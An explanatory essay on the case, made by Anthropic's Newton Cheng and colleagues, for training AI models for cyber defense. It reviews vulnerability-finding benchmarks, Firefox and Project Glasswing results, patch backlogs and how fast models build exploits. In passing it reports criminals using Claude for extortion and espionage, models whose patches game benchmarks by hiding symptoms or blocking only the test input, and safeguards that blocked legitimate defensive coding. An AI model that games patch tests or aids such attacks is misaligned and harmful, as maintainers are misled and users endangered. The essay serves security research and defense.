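# Newton Cheng's case for putting AI in the hands of cyber defenders

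## What does Newton Cheng argue, and which of the statements are his?

Newton Cheng is a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, and has led the cybersecurity work of its Frontier Red Team. In computer security, a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weak points before a real attacker does. Anthropic's team tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities and prototypes defenses. Cheng and his colleagues argue that AI developers should deliberately improve their models for defensive security work and put them in defenders' hands before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic makes the same argument under its own name, sometimes in identical words, so Cheng's statements are easy to confuse with the company's.

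Cheng leads Anthropic's cyber misuse team under the title "Frontier Red Team, Cyber Lead", according to an undated profile, *Newton Cheng*, from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The profile describes his work as modeling cyber threats and building harder, more realistic tests of what models can do. The Frontier Red Team is a small technical group within Anthropic's Policy organization, according to the company's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. Its stated mission is to speed up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them", according to the team's page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. Logan Graham leads the whole team, as Revell (2026) noted in July in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*.

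It is unclear whether Cheng still holds the cyber role. Reporters gave him the title in April 2026, and he signed a team post as late as June 8. Some time after that, Anthropic advertised a job with almost the same title, *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. The company describes a new team, still forming inside the Frontier Red Team, whose head would oversee all of its "mission-driven research" on defending the world against advanced cyber capabilities. That job is broader than the misuse testing in Cheng's profile, and it could sit above his or replace it. Anthropic names nobody in the advertisement and mentions no departure.

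### The terms of the argument

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not want. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues published an example in February 2026 from CGIF, a library for handling GIF images. The library's code relied on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. An image built to break that assumption makes the program write past the end of the memory it has set aside.

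An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses such a flaw to gain access or cause damage. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be hard. A file that crashes a program proves that the flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the crash does not prove an attacker could do harm with the flaw. To do harm, the attacker typically has to get past any protections around the program and make it run code of the attacker's choosing.

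A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day until the maintainers know about it. After public disclosure, it becomes an N-day for as long as some devices remain unpatched. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. This gap helps attackers because they can compare the software before and after the fix to find where the flaw was, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*.

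A skill or tool is dual-use if it serves both attackers and defenders. Finding flaws is the clearest example, because a maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it start with the same search. By contrast, writing malware mostly helps attackers and writing patches mostly helps defenders, though even a patch reveals something about the flaw it fixes once it is public.

The offense-defense balance is the question of whether a given change helps attackers or defenders more, by letting them succeed more often or with fewer resources. Anthropic was pessimistic about this balance in the summer of 2025. In *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), the company observed that AI speeds up simple exploits, and that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. It therefore expected "starker challenges for defenders,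 at least in the near term". The case for defenders is a response to that forecast.

### The argument, premise by premise

The fullest statement is Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which the company released alongside its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI models are now useful for security work in practice, and no longer only in theory.
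2. Attackers already use them.
3. Models gain cyber skill as a by-product of general progress, whether or not the developer aims at it.
4. Defenders who wait for that by-product will fall behind.
5. So developers should train models for the skills defenders need, and defenders should start using them early.

Anthropic's main evidence for the first premise is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the summer of 2025, the competing teams used large language models, including Claude, to build automated systems that searched millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities to patch. Besides the flaws planted in the contest code, the teams found real ones that nobody had known about, though they patched only some of these, even in a contest built around repair. The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones, which only test whether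 a system can find what the organizers already know is there.

Anthropic's own trials that year were more mixed. It had entered Claude in seven contests designed mainly for people, several of them "capture the flag" events, in which competitors solve security puzzles to recover a hidden piece of text. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students, and solved 19 of 20 challenges in an event that set AI agents against humans. It solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events. In a two-day college competition, where teams defend a network against live human attackers, it finished sixth of nine. In 2025, "useful in practice" therefore meant fast at routine work but no help with the hardest problems. By May 2026, however, Cheng and colleagues were reporting complete exploits by a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, against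 some of the world's most widely used software.

The evidence for the second premise comes from Anthropic's Safeguards team, which looks for misuse of Claude and stops it. In a case the company calls "vibe hacking", a cybercriminal used Claude to build a large-scale data extortion scheme that Anthropic says would previously have taken a whole team. Safeguards also detected and countered the use of Claude in espionage against targets that included critical telecommunications infrastructure. Anthropic was cautious about linking that actor to China, describing characteristics "consistent with Chinese APT operations". APTs, or advanced persistent threats, are patient, well-resourced hacking groups, many of which work for governments.

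Anthropic is the only source for both cases, and both involve people it caught. They show that attackers use the models, which is all the premise requires, but they don't show how common the practice was or how much damage it added. In June 2026 Anthropic published a broader analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Preparatory work such as writing malware was still the most common use, but attackers were also using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and the attacks were becoming more autonomous.

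The third premise is that models gain these skills as they get better at programming, because finding a flaw means reading code, working out what its programmers assumed and thinking of an input that breaks the assumption. Anthropic describes Claude's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in contest puzzles as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude's success rate doubled in six months on one set of contest puzzles and in four months on a test built from real software flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program to share Mythos Preview with selected defenders, Anthropic likewise attributed that model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

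If this is right, declining to teach models to hack will not keep them from learning how, unless the developer also gives up on making them better programmers. The proposal to train them for defense is then easier to accept, because they will gain much of the offensive skill anyway.

Anthropic asserts the fourth premise more than it argues for it. It gives urgency as its reason for not wanting "to rely on general model progress alone to better equip defenders". Its other writing contains better reasons. Attackers and defenders both gain the cyber skills that come with general progress, but attackers can do more with them because they need to succeed only once. Fixing a flaw is also harder than finding one, because a patch has to remove the flaw without disturbing anything the program is supposed to do, and a model often has to infer from the code what that is. General progress could therefore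 still leave defenders with a growing number of known but unfixed flaws.

But the fourth premise can fail. Defenders have access to their own source code and permission to test it, so if they adopted the tools faster than attackers did, general progress might favor them without any special training. Something like this seems to have happened for a few months in 2026. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the Claude model of the day was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. They thought the gap was unlikely to last very long. So the fourth premise is best read as saying that any advantage general progress gives defenders is temporary, and that they have to use it before it ends.

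The conclusion contains recommendations for two groups. Developers should put research effort into defensive skills, as Anthropic did when it assigned a small team to improve Sonnet 4.5 at finding and patching flaws while leaving out work that clearly favors attackers. Defenders should start experimenting now, in as many organizations as possible, with uses such as automated code review and sorting security alerts, and should build tests that show whether the tools help. Anthropic said it would keep catching and banning attackers, but it called models that empower defenders "the most scalable solution". It also conceded that adoption is only part of the answer and that new software needs to be secure by design.

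### Who signed what

*Building AI for cyber defenders* has no personal byline. Anthropic published it on its red team's blog on September 29, 2025 and on its main site on October 3. Cheng may well have contributed to it, given his job, but the text is Anthropic's.

His name enters four months later. In early February 2026 Carlini and colleagues, Cheng among them, recalled that "last fall, we wrote that we believed we were at an inflection point", repeated that it was time to accelerate defensive use of AI, and added that the evidence since then had only reinforced the view. That sentence is the firmest link between Cheng and the 2025 argument. He signed these posts in 2026:

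- Early February, Carlini and colleagues, on more than 500 serious flaws that Claude found in open-source software. Cheng is fourth of seven, after three authors who share equal credit.
- March 6, two posts on the Firefox browser, one by Ben Asher and colleagues on the flaws Claude found there and a companion by Ben Asher and colleagues on a single exploit. Cheng is fourth of five on both.
- April 7, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Cheng is second of 26, in a leading group of seven whose names run alphabetically.
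- May 22, Cheng and colleagues, on tests of exploit writing. Cheng is first of five.
- June 8, Xiao and colleagues, on N-days. Cheng is fourth of eight, and the order is alphabetical after the first name.

When authors are listed alphabetically, the order doesn't show who did the work. Cheng put his name to the claims in jointly signed pieces, but he may not have written them. The May post is the closest to a statement of his own, because he is listed first and the order isn't alphabetical.

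Most of the text in these posts reports measurements. The case for defenders appears at the beginnings and ends, and it becomes more urgent over the five months. In February the authors wanted to secure as much code as possible "while the window exists". In May, Cheng and his co-authors estimated how long the window would last. They expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. By June the advice was to install patches faster, because a model could now turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours.

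A search for Cheng's name finds no talks. *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025), the Frontier Red Team's presentation at the DEF CON 33 security conference in August 2025, was by his colleague Keane Lucas.

### What Cheng told the press

Cheng spoke to reporters in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to the partners in Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. He told The Verge that the model would ideally give cyber defenders a "head start" against their adversaries (Field, 2026, *A new Anthropic model found security problems*). He also described the program's funding of up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. He would not discuss the model's successes beyond the examples Anthropic had already published, or name the government officials the company had briefed. The phrase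 "head start" is hardly distinctive, since Anthropic's web page *Claude Project Glasswing* also uses it, describing the program as "giving their defenders a head start."

A head start also differs somewhat from the 2025 proposal. Anthropic had then trained a generally available model toward defensive skills. Mythos Preview, as Field noted, had no specific training for cybersecurity, and defenders benefited from getting it earlier. That advantage ends once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, so the forecast of 6 to 12 months matters a great deal to the argument.

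The most dramatic line credited to Cheng is probably not his own wording. Fast Company Middle East's *Did Anthropic just soft-launch the scariest AI model yet?* quotes him, from a VentureBeat interview, on what could follow as such models spread: "The fallout–for economies, public safety, and national security–could be severe." The journalist, Mark Sullivan, called this blunt and found the choice of the word "fallout" ominous. But the identical sentence appears in Anthropic's unsigned Glasswing announcement of April 7, and Fortune (2026) attributed it to the company's blog post that day. Cheng may have repeated the line aloud, or VentureBeat may have received it as a prepared statement. In either case, the wording is Anthropic's, so it is poor evidence of how Cheng himself would describe the danger.

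## What did Anthropic train into Claude Sonnet 4.5, and how well did it find and patch flaws?

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic began to act on its own advice about equipping defenders. A small research team worked on the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in source code, patch them, and test for weaknesses in simulated versions of deployed systems. The team left out advanced exploitation and malware writing. CyberScoop reported that the company also worked with Carnegie Mellon University to try the model on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practicing attack and defense.

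Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, its frontier model from two months earlier, at finding vulnerabilities and at several other cyber skills, while being cheaper and faster. We can't tell from what the company published how much of this came from the team's work. Anthropic did not describe the training method or report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the cyber work. Sonnet 4.5 was also a newer general model, and Anthropic says Claude's cyber skills grow as the model improves overall.

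### Finding flaws

Anthropic relied mainly on two outside benchmarks. The older one, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), uses 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. In one task, the agent gets the files of a website that asks for one-time passwords. It has to notice that a file contains the username and password, find a programming error that lets it skip the one-time password, and combine the two to reach the secret text. In the competitions, the first team to solve the easiest task took 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took almost 25 hours. In 2024, models working without hints solved no task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

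Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9%. (Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks because they were difficult to set up.) Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely to solve a task in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. One task required extracting malware from recorded network traffic, then decompiling and decrypting it. Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

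The second benchmark, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), is closer to real security work. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. The agent receives the unpatched code, typically hundreds of thousands of lines, and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

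The benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw that someone else has already found. The description usually gives the flaw's approximate location and cause. When Wang and colleagues withheld it, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs.

Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 17.9% in the original tests. Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with a limit of $2 per flaw. When Anthropic removed the limit and allowed 30 trials, it reproduced 66.7% of the flaws. This cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 per trial, so the improvement seems to have come from making more attempts rather than spending more on each one.

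Anthropic also counted flaws that nobody had reported before. Sonnet 4 found them in about 2% of targets. Sonnet 4.5 found them in 5% with a single trial, and in over 33% of projects with thirty trials.

### What repeated trials can find

Thirty trials helped much less than the single-trial rate would suggest. If each trial had an independent 5% chance of finding a new flaw in any given project, all thirty would fail about 21% of the time (0.95^30), so Claude would find a new flaw in about 79% of projects. The observed share was about a third. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have counted "targets" and "projects" somewhat differently, but the gap is large.

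The likely explanation is that the successes cluster in easier targets. As a simplified example, if a third of the projects had a 15% chance per trial and the rest had none, the average would be 5%, and thirty trials would succeed in about 33% of projects. Known flaws showed the same pattern. If each had an independent 28.9% chance of being reproduced per trial, thirty trials would have reproduced nearly all of them, but a third were not reproduced.

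Other tests support this. Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded on only about 10% of tasks whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and such tasks make up 65.7% of the benchmark. In *CyberGym-E2E*, a successor benchmark, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) found that agents retrying a failed task without guidance mostly failed again because they repeated similar mistakes. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 why its first attempt had failed raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. The eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested solved 27.2% of the tasks between them, compared with 17.9% for the best single model. A defender who has already run one model many times may therefore gain more from switching models than from running it again.

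Clustering helps an attacker who doesn't care which project is vulnerable. At 5% per project, one trial on each of twenty unrelated projects gives a 64% chance of finding at least one new flaw. A maintainer responsible for one particular project can't switch to an easier one. If flaws in that project are hard to find, thirty failed trials don't show that it is safe, since a better model or a skilled person may still find one. Song (2025), one of CyberGym's creators, cited Sonnet 4.5's 67% in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* as a sign that the balance is moving toward attackers, because defenders must patch everything.

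I would qualify that in one respect.

 

If attackers use similar models, a maintainer who runs one first would find the flaws that attackers would find most easily. The maintainer then has to remove only the flaws that attackers could find, but a project may contain many of those, and one successful trial finds only one.

### Scores since 2025

Both benchmarks have largely become too easy for newer models. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all 35 on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online rendering of the cyber chapter in the company's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst. Depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test,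 so a lead of a few points at the top means little. Anthropic dropped CyberGym "due to saturation", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic now uses its own, harder test, which gives the model no hints about where a flaw might be. It covers about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. These rates are not comparable with the 5% from 2025 because Anthropic chose only entry points where some input was known to cause a crash.

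Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks", yet it found flaws about as often as the Mythos models, which are better at exploiting them. By 2026, general progress was enough to produce a model that was good at finding flaws. Anthropic's deliberate cyber training in 2025 may still have given defenders this ability sooner, but nobody outside the company can tell without an ablation.

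### Patching

Anthropic called its 2025 work on patching preliminary. It gave Sonnet 4.5 vulnerabilities from CyberGym to patch, with a description of each and information about what the program was doing when it crashed. Claude then compared the patches with those human developers had written and judged 15% to be equivalent in effect.

That figure probably undercounts the correct patches, because developers can often fix a flaw in several valid ways. If a program copies too much data into a small area of memory, for example, one developer might reject the oversized input and another might enlarge the area. Anthropic acknowledged that a judge looking for a match with one fix may reject the other. Its researchers examined a sample of the highest-scoring patches by hand and found them functionally identical to the human ones. This check could catch bad patches that Claude had accepted, but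 not good ones that it had rejected. The human patches were also an imperfect standard, since Wang and colleagues found 18 cases in which the developers' original fix was incomplete.

Shi and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the input that had crashed the program no longer did so and the developers' existing tests still passed. Experts checked that those tests cover the affected code, and the agent could not edit them. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 patched 77.4% of the flaws, about five times the share in Anthropic's experiment. The agent also had the crashing input and could build and run the program, so the two experiments differed in more than how they graded patches.

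The researchers also had agents do the whole job, from finding a flaw to fixing it. These are the results with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, except in the row without a spending limit:

| Model | Patches a flaw when given the crash | Finds a flaw unaided | Finds and patches a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
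| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

The Sonnet 4.5 figures come from an initial set of 615 tasks and the others from an expanded set of 920. Sonnet 4.5 patched about 59% of the flaws it found, and GPT-5.4 patched about 97% of those it found, though flaws that a model can find are probably easier than average to fix.

These results seem to contradict Anthropic's view that patching flaws is harder than finding them, but much depends on what counts as a patch. Models can now fairly easily stop a known crash without failing the existing tests. Writing a change that a maintainer would accept is a higher standard, and the tests don't measure it directly.

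*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes several ways for a bad patch to pass a benchmark's tests. An agent can disable the affected feature, bypass the code that crashes, or block only the particular input used in the test. It may also find the real fix in the project's version history if the testers left that accessible. A patch that hides the symptom can be worse than none, because it gives the maintainers false assurance. Developers also increasingly use passing attempts as training examples or rewards, so a company could end up teaching its model to write superficial fixes.

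Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the passing patches in their own results added a check at the point of the crash but left the underlying defect in place. They recommend treating AI-written patches as candidates for review.

Other tests have produced much lower scores. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. It found that 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed on both security and functionality. The most common failure was valid code that made the wrong repair because the model had misunderstood the problem. Success rates ranged from 45% for infinite loops to zero for input validation flaws, where a program fails to check the data it receives. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tested ten models and several repair agents on real vulnerabilities, and the best approach fixed 23.0% of them.

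Endor Labs, a security vendor, tested the much newer Claude Fable 5 on fixing vulnerabilities in real code. The model's changes passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases but the security tests in only 19.0%. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered that score, since Anthropic later reported that they blocked far more defensive coding than the safeguards in its successor, Fable 5.1. The tests differ too much in models, programming languages and grading to average their results, but the high scores come from tests that give the agent an input that reliably reproduces the crash, which makes patching easier.

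### Use by security teams

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had several organizations try it on their own work. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, said the model cut its security agents' average intake time for vulnerabilities by 44% and improved their accuracy by 25%. These figures are for handling vulnerability reports, not repairing the flaws. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave no figures, but its chief scientist saw "strong promise" in using Claude to invent attack scenarios for testing defenses. Both companies are business partners of Anthropic, which published their comments in its own announcement.

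Anthropic also recommended automated security reviews in Claude Code, its programming tool. A team can add these to its CI/CD pipeline, the automatic steps that test and release each change to a program, so that the model looks for vulnerabilities before new code reaches users. A sample scan in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* covers 247 files and examines how the program authenticates users and handles their input. By September 2026 the company was also selling Claude Security, which scans existing code with Mythos 5.1 and suggests patches for a person to review.

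CyberGym and its successor provide little evidence of how well such a scanner performs on login and input-handling flaws. Both depend on software that crashes the program when it detects a memory error, but a login page that admits the wrong person usually keeps running.

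## Do defenders gain when flaws are found faster than they are patched?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, tells the maintainers, writes a fix, releases it, and installs it on the machines that run the software. In 2026, AI sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps. Defenders have clearly gained where one organization controls most of these steps, as Mozilla does with its Firefox browser. In open-source software generally, Anthropic has lately been reporting flaws more than six times as fast as it sees maintainers fix them.

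### More than 500 flaws, three of them described

The February 2026 post that Cheng co-signed reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no instructions on using the tools and built no special software to guide its search. Some of the flaws were decades old, even though fuzzers had been running against some of the projects for years.

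In Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, Claude found no flaws by fuzzing or reading the code. It then read the project's change history, noticed an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, Claude searched for functions that programmers often misuse and found code that joined pieces of text without checking that the result would fit. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because many conditions have to hold first.

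The researchers focused on memory errors because a crash makes them fairly easy to confirm. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's staff then checked each flaw and wrote the first patches by hand, bringing in outside researchers as the number of flaws grew.

The authors described only three of the 500, so outsiders could judge the method but not the severity of the rest. Critics raised the same problem with Anthropic's claim in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity thought it odd that the company had publicly identified just one. Aspen Digital made a similar point about the raw data behind the May results.

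Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. Since May it has partly made up for this by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding and revealing the details once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account in the meantime. In June, Garrity found only 27 fixed flaws on this public list, although Anthropic had cited 88 published advisories. By November the list was much longer and included the FreeBSD flaw that he had noticed was missing.

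### Firefox

Anthropic's work with Mozilla is easier to judge because Mozilla assigned the severity ratings. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

Claude reported its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. By the time three Anthropic researchers had confirmed it and filed a report with a proposed patch, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that Anthropic hadn't checked. Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 files and eventually sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in Firefox 148.

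Only about one in five reports led to a recognized vulnerability. Mozilla had the staff to sort through the rest, but a volunteer project might not have. The Firefox team said that small test cases, detailed demonstrations of the flaw, and candidate patches helped it trust the reports. Mozilla wrote its own fixes, so the candidate patches seem to have helped mainly by explaining the problem.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting these flaws. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both required a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can do.

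### Glasswing's first month

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners and a stronger model. By May 22, Anthropic and the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false positive rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148.

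Companies can act quickly on flaws in their own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026), a Japanese trade report, gives a later figure for Glasswing of more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

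### From report to patch

The public evidence is better for open-source software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects, and by May Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings were often too high.

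Anthropic tracks what happens next on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted its first counts on a security mailing list, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculated that maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws. In Anthropic's update of November 2, the share was about 12%:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
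|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled while the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled. Over those five months, the total number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number patched rose by 532.

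These percentages make maintainers look somewhat slower than they are, partly because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some are probably false alarms, and it may miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. But the recent reports don't fully explain the low percentages. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, only 39% of the 1,596 flaws reported by then would have been patched more than five months later. The true share could be higher if the May total contained many duplicates, which Anthropic has since begun removing, according to *About this dashboard* (2026).

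Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would leave out the slowest cases. Several maintainers told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Checking is slow too. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the others duplicate known bugs or concern problems that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. In June, Garrity estimated that clearing the list of candidates would take about 2.4 years at the pace so far. The same calculation with November's backlog and the average pace since May gives a little over four years, though many candidates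 may never merit a report.

A growing backlog doesn't in itself make anyone less safe, because a flaw known only to Anthropic and a maintainer is about as dangerous as it was before they found it. The danger grows when somebody else finds it or the details become public. Under the usual industry convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes the details after 90 days even if there is no patch. This deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but that helps little if they lack time rather than willingness. In February, Carlini and colleagues doubted that 90-day windows would survive the volume of AI-found flaws.

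Garrity noticed that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the deadline, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. He saw this as a test of whether the company would follow its own policy. But keeping the flaws secret was probably safer for people running the unpatched software, at least until an attacker found them too.

### From patch to installed fix

Releasing a patch starts another race, in which defenders try to install it before attackers use it to build an exploit. Building one used to take scarce expertise and time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues, including Cheng, measured how much AI could shorten the time needed to build an exploit.

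The researchers gave Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models could see the source code changes for Firefox, but for Windows they had only the compiled programs, automated reconstructions of the code, and Microsoft's public notices. An exploit counted only if it gained forbidden access on the unpatched version, and Firefox exploits also had to fail on the patched version.

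Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in each of the Firefox and Windows tests. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model usage. With its safeguards turned off, Opus 4.8, which was generally available, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

Most of the patches did not yield an exploit, and the exploits that worked were only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine rather than the full browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

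But defenders are slow enough that even a partial shortcut matters. Firefox updates itself, yet the fixes in the study were public in its source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Hospitals and factories often wait much longer because their equipment can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or can't be switched off.

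Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* gives a more dramatic figure from the company Cogent Security: the average time from disclosure to working exploit fell from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day in April 2026. Averages for recent months can be too low because they leave out exploits that haven't appeared yet. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Neither the laboratory tests nor the Cogent average shows how far this prediction has come true.

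Installing patches faster, as Xiao and colleagues advised, leaves less time to check that they won't break the systems they protect. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a small group of customers first. The update was not a patch for a flaw, but hurried patching carries the same risk. Releasing a patch in stages limits the damage if it is faulty, but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

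### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, has made the optimistic case that this work can eventually be finished. A program contains a finite number of flaws, he argues, so if defenders find and fix them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have little to use. On this view, the backlog of 2026 consists of decades of old mistakes that need to be cleared only once.

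The pessimistic view is that other flaws keep replacing the ones that are fixed. Programmers write new code, increasingly with AI, and some of it is faulty. Stronger models can also find old flaws that earlier models missed. Defenders need to reduce the number of flaws that attackers' best models can find in the software people are running. Installed fixes lower that number, while new code and stronger attackers raise it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic, in a draft that leaked before the launch of Mythos, warned of models whose exploits would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

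The Firefox results partly support both views. New code from a few weeks of development can hardly explain the rise from 22 flaws to 271, so the first search must have missed many old ones. A stronger model, and perhaps a more thorough search by Mozilla's own staff, then found them. One successful scan therefore doesn't make a program safe. But Mozilla also fixed all 271, and if the next comparable model finds only a few dozen, the number of undiscovered flaws in Firefox is falling.

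Researchers could help settle the question by scanning the same projects repeatedly with the same model and budget, and recording when each flaw entered the code. If the scans found fewer flaws over time, and most of those were recent, that would support Stamos's view. If the number of old flaws found jumped with each new model, that would show that earlier models had been unable to find some of them.

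The overlap between independent searches would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If its 80 flaws are also a fifth of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 400. The real total would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

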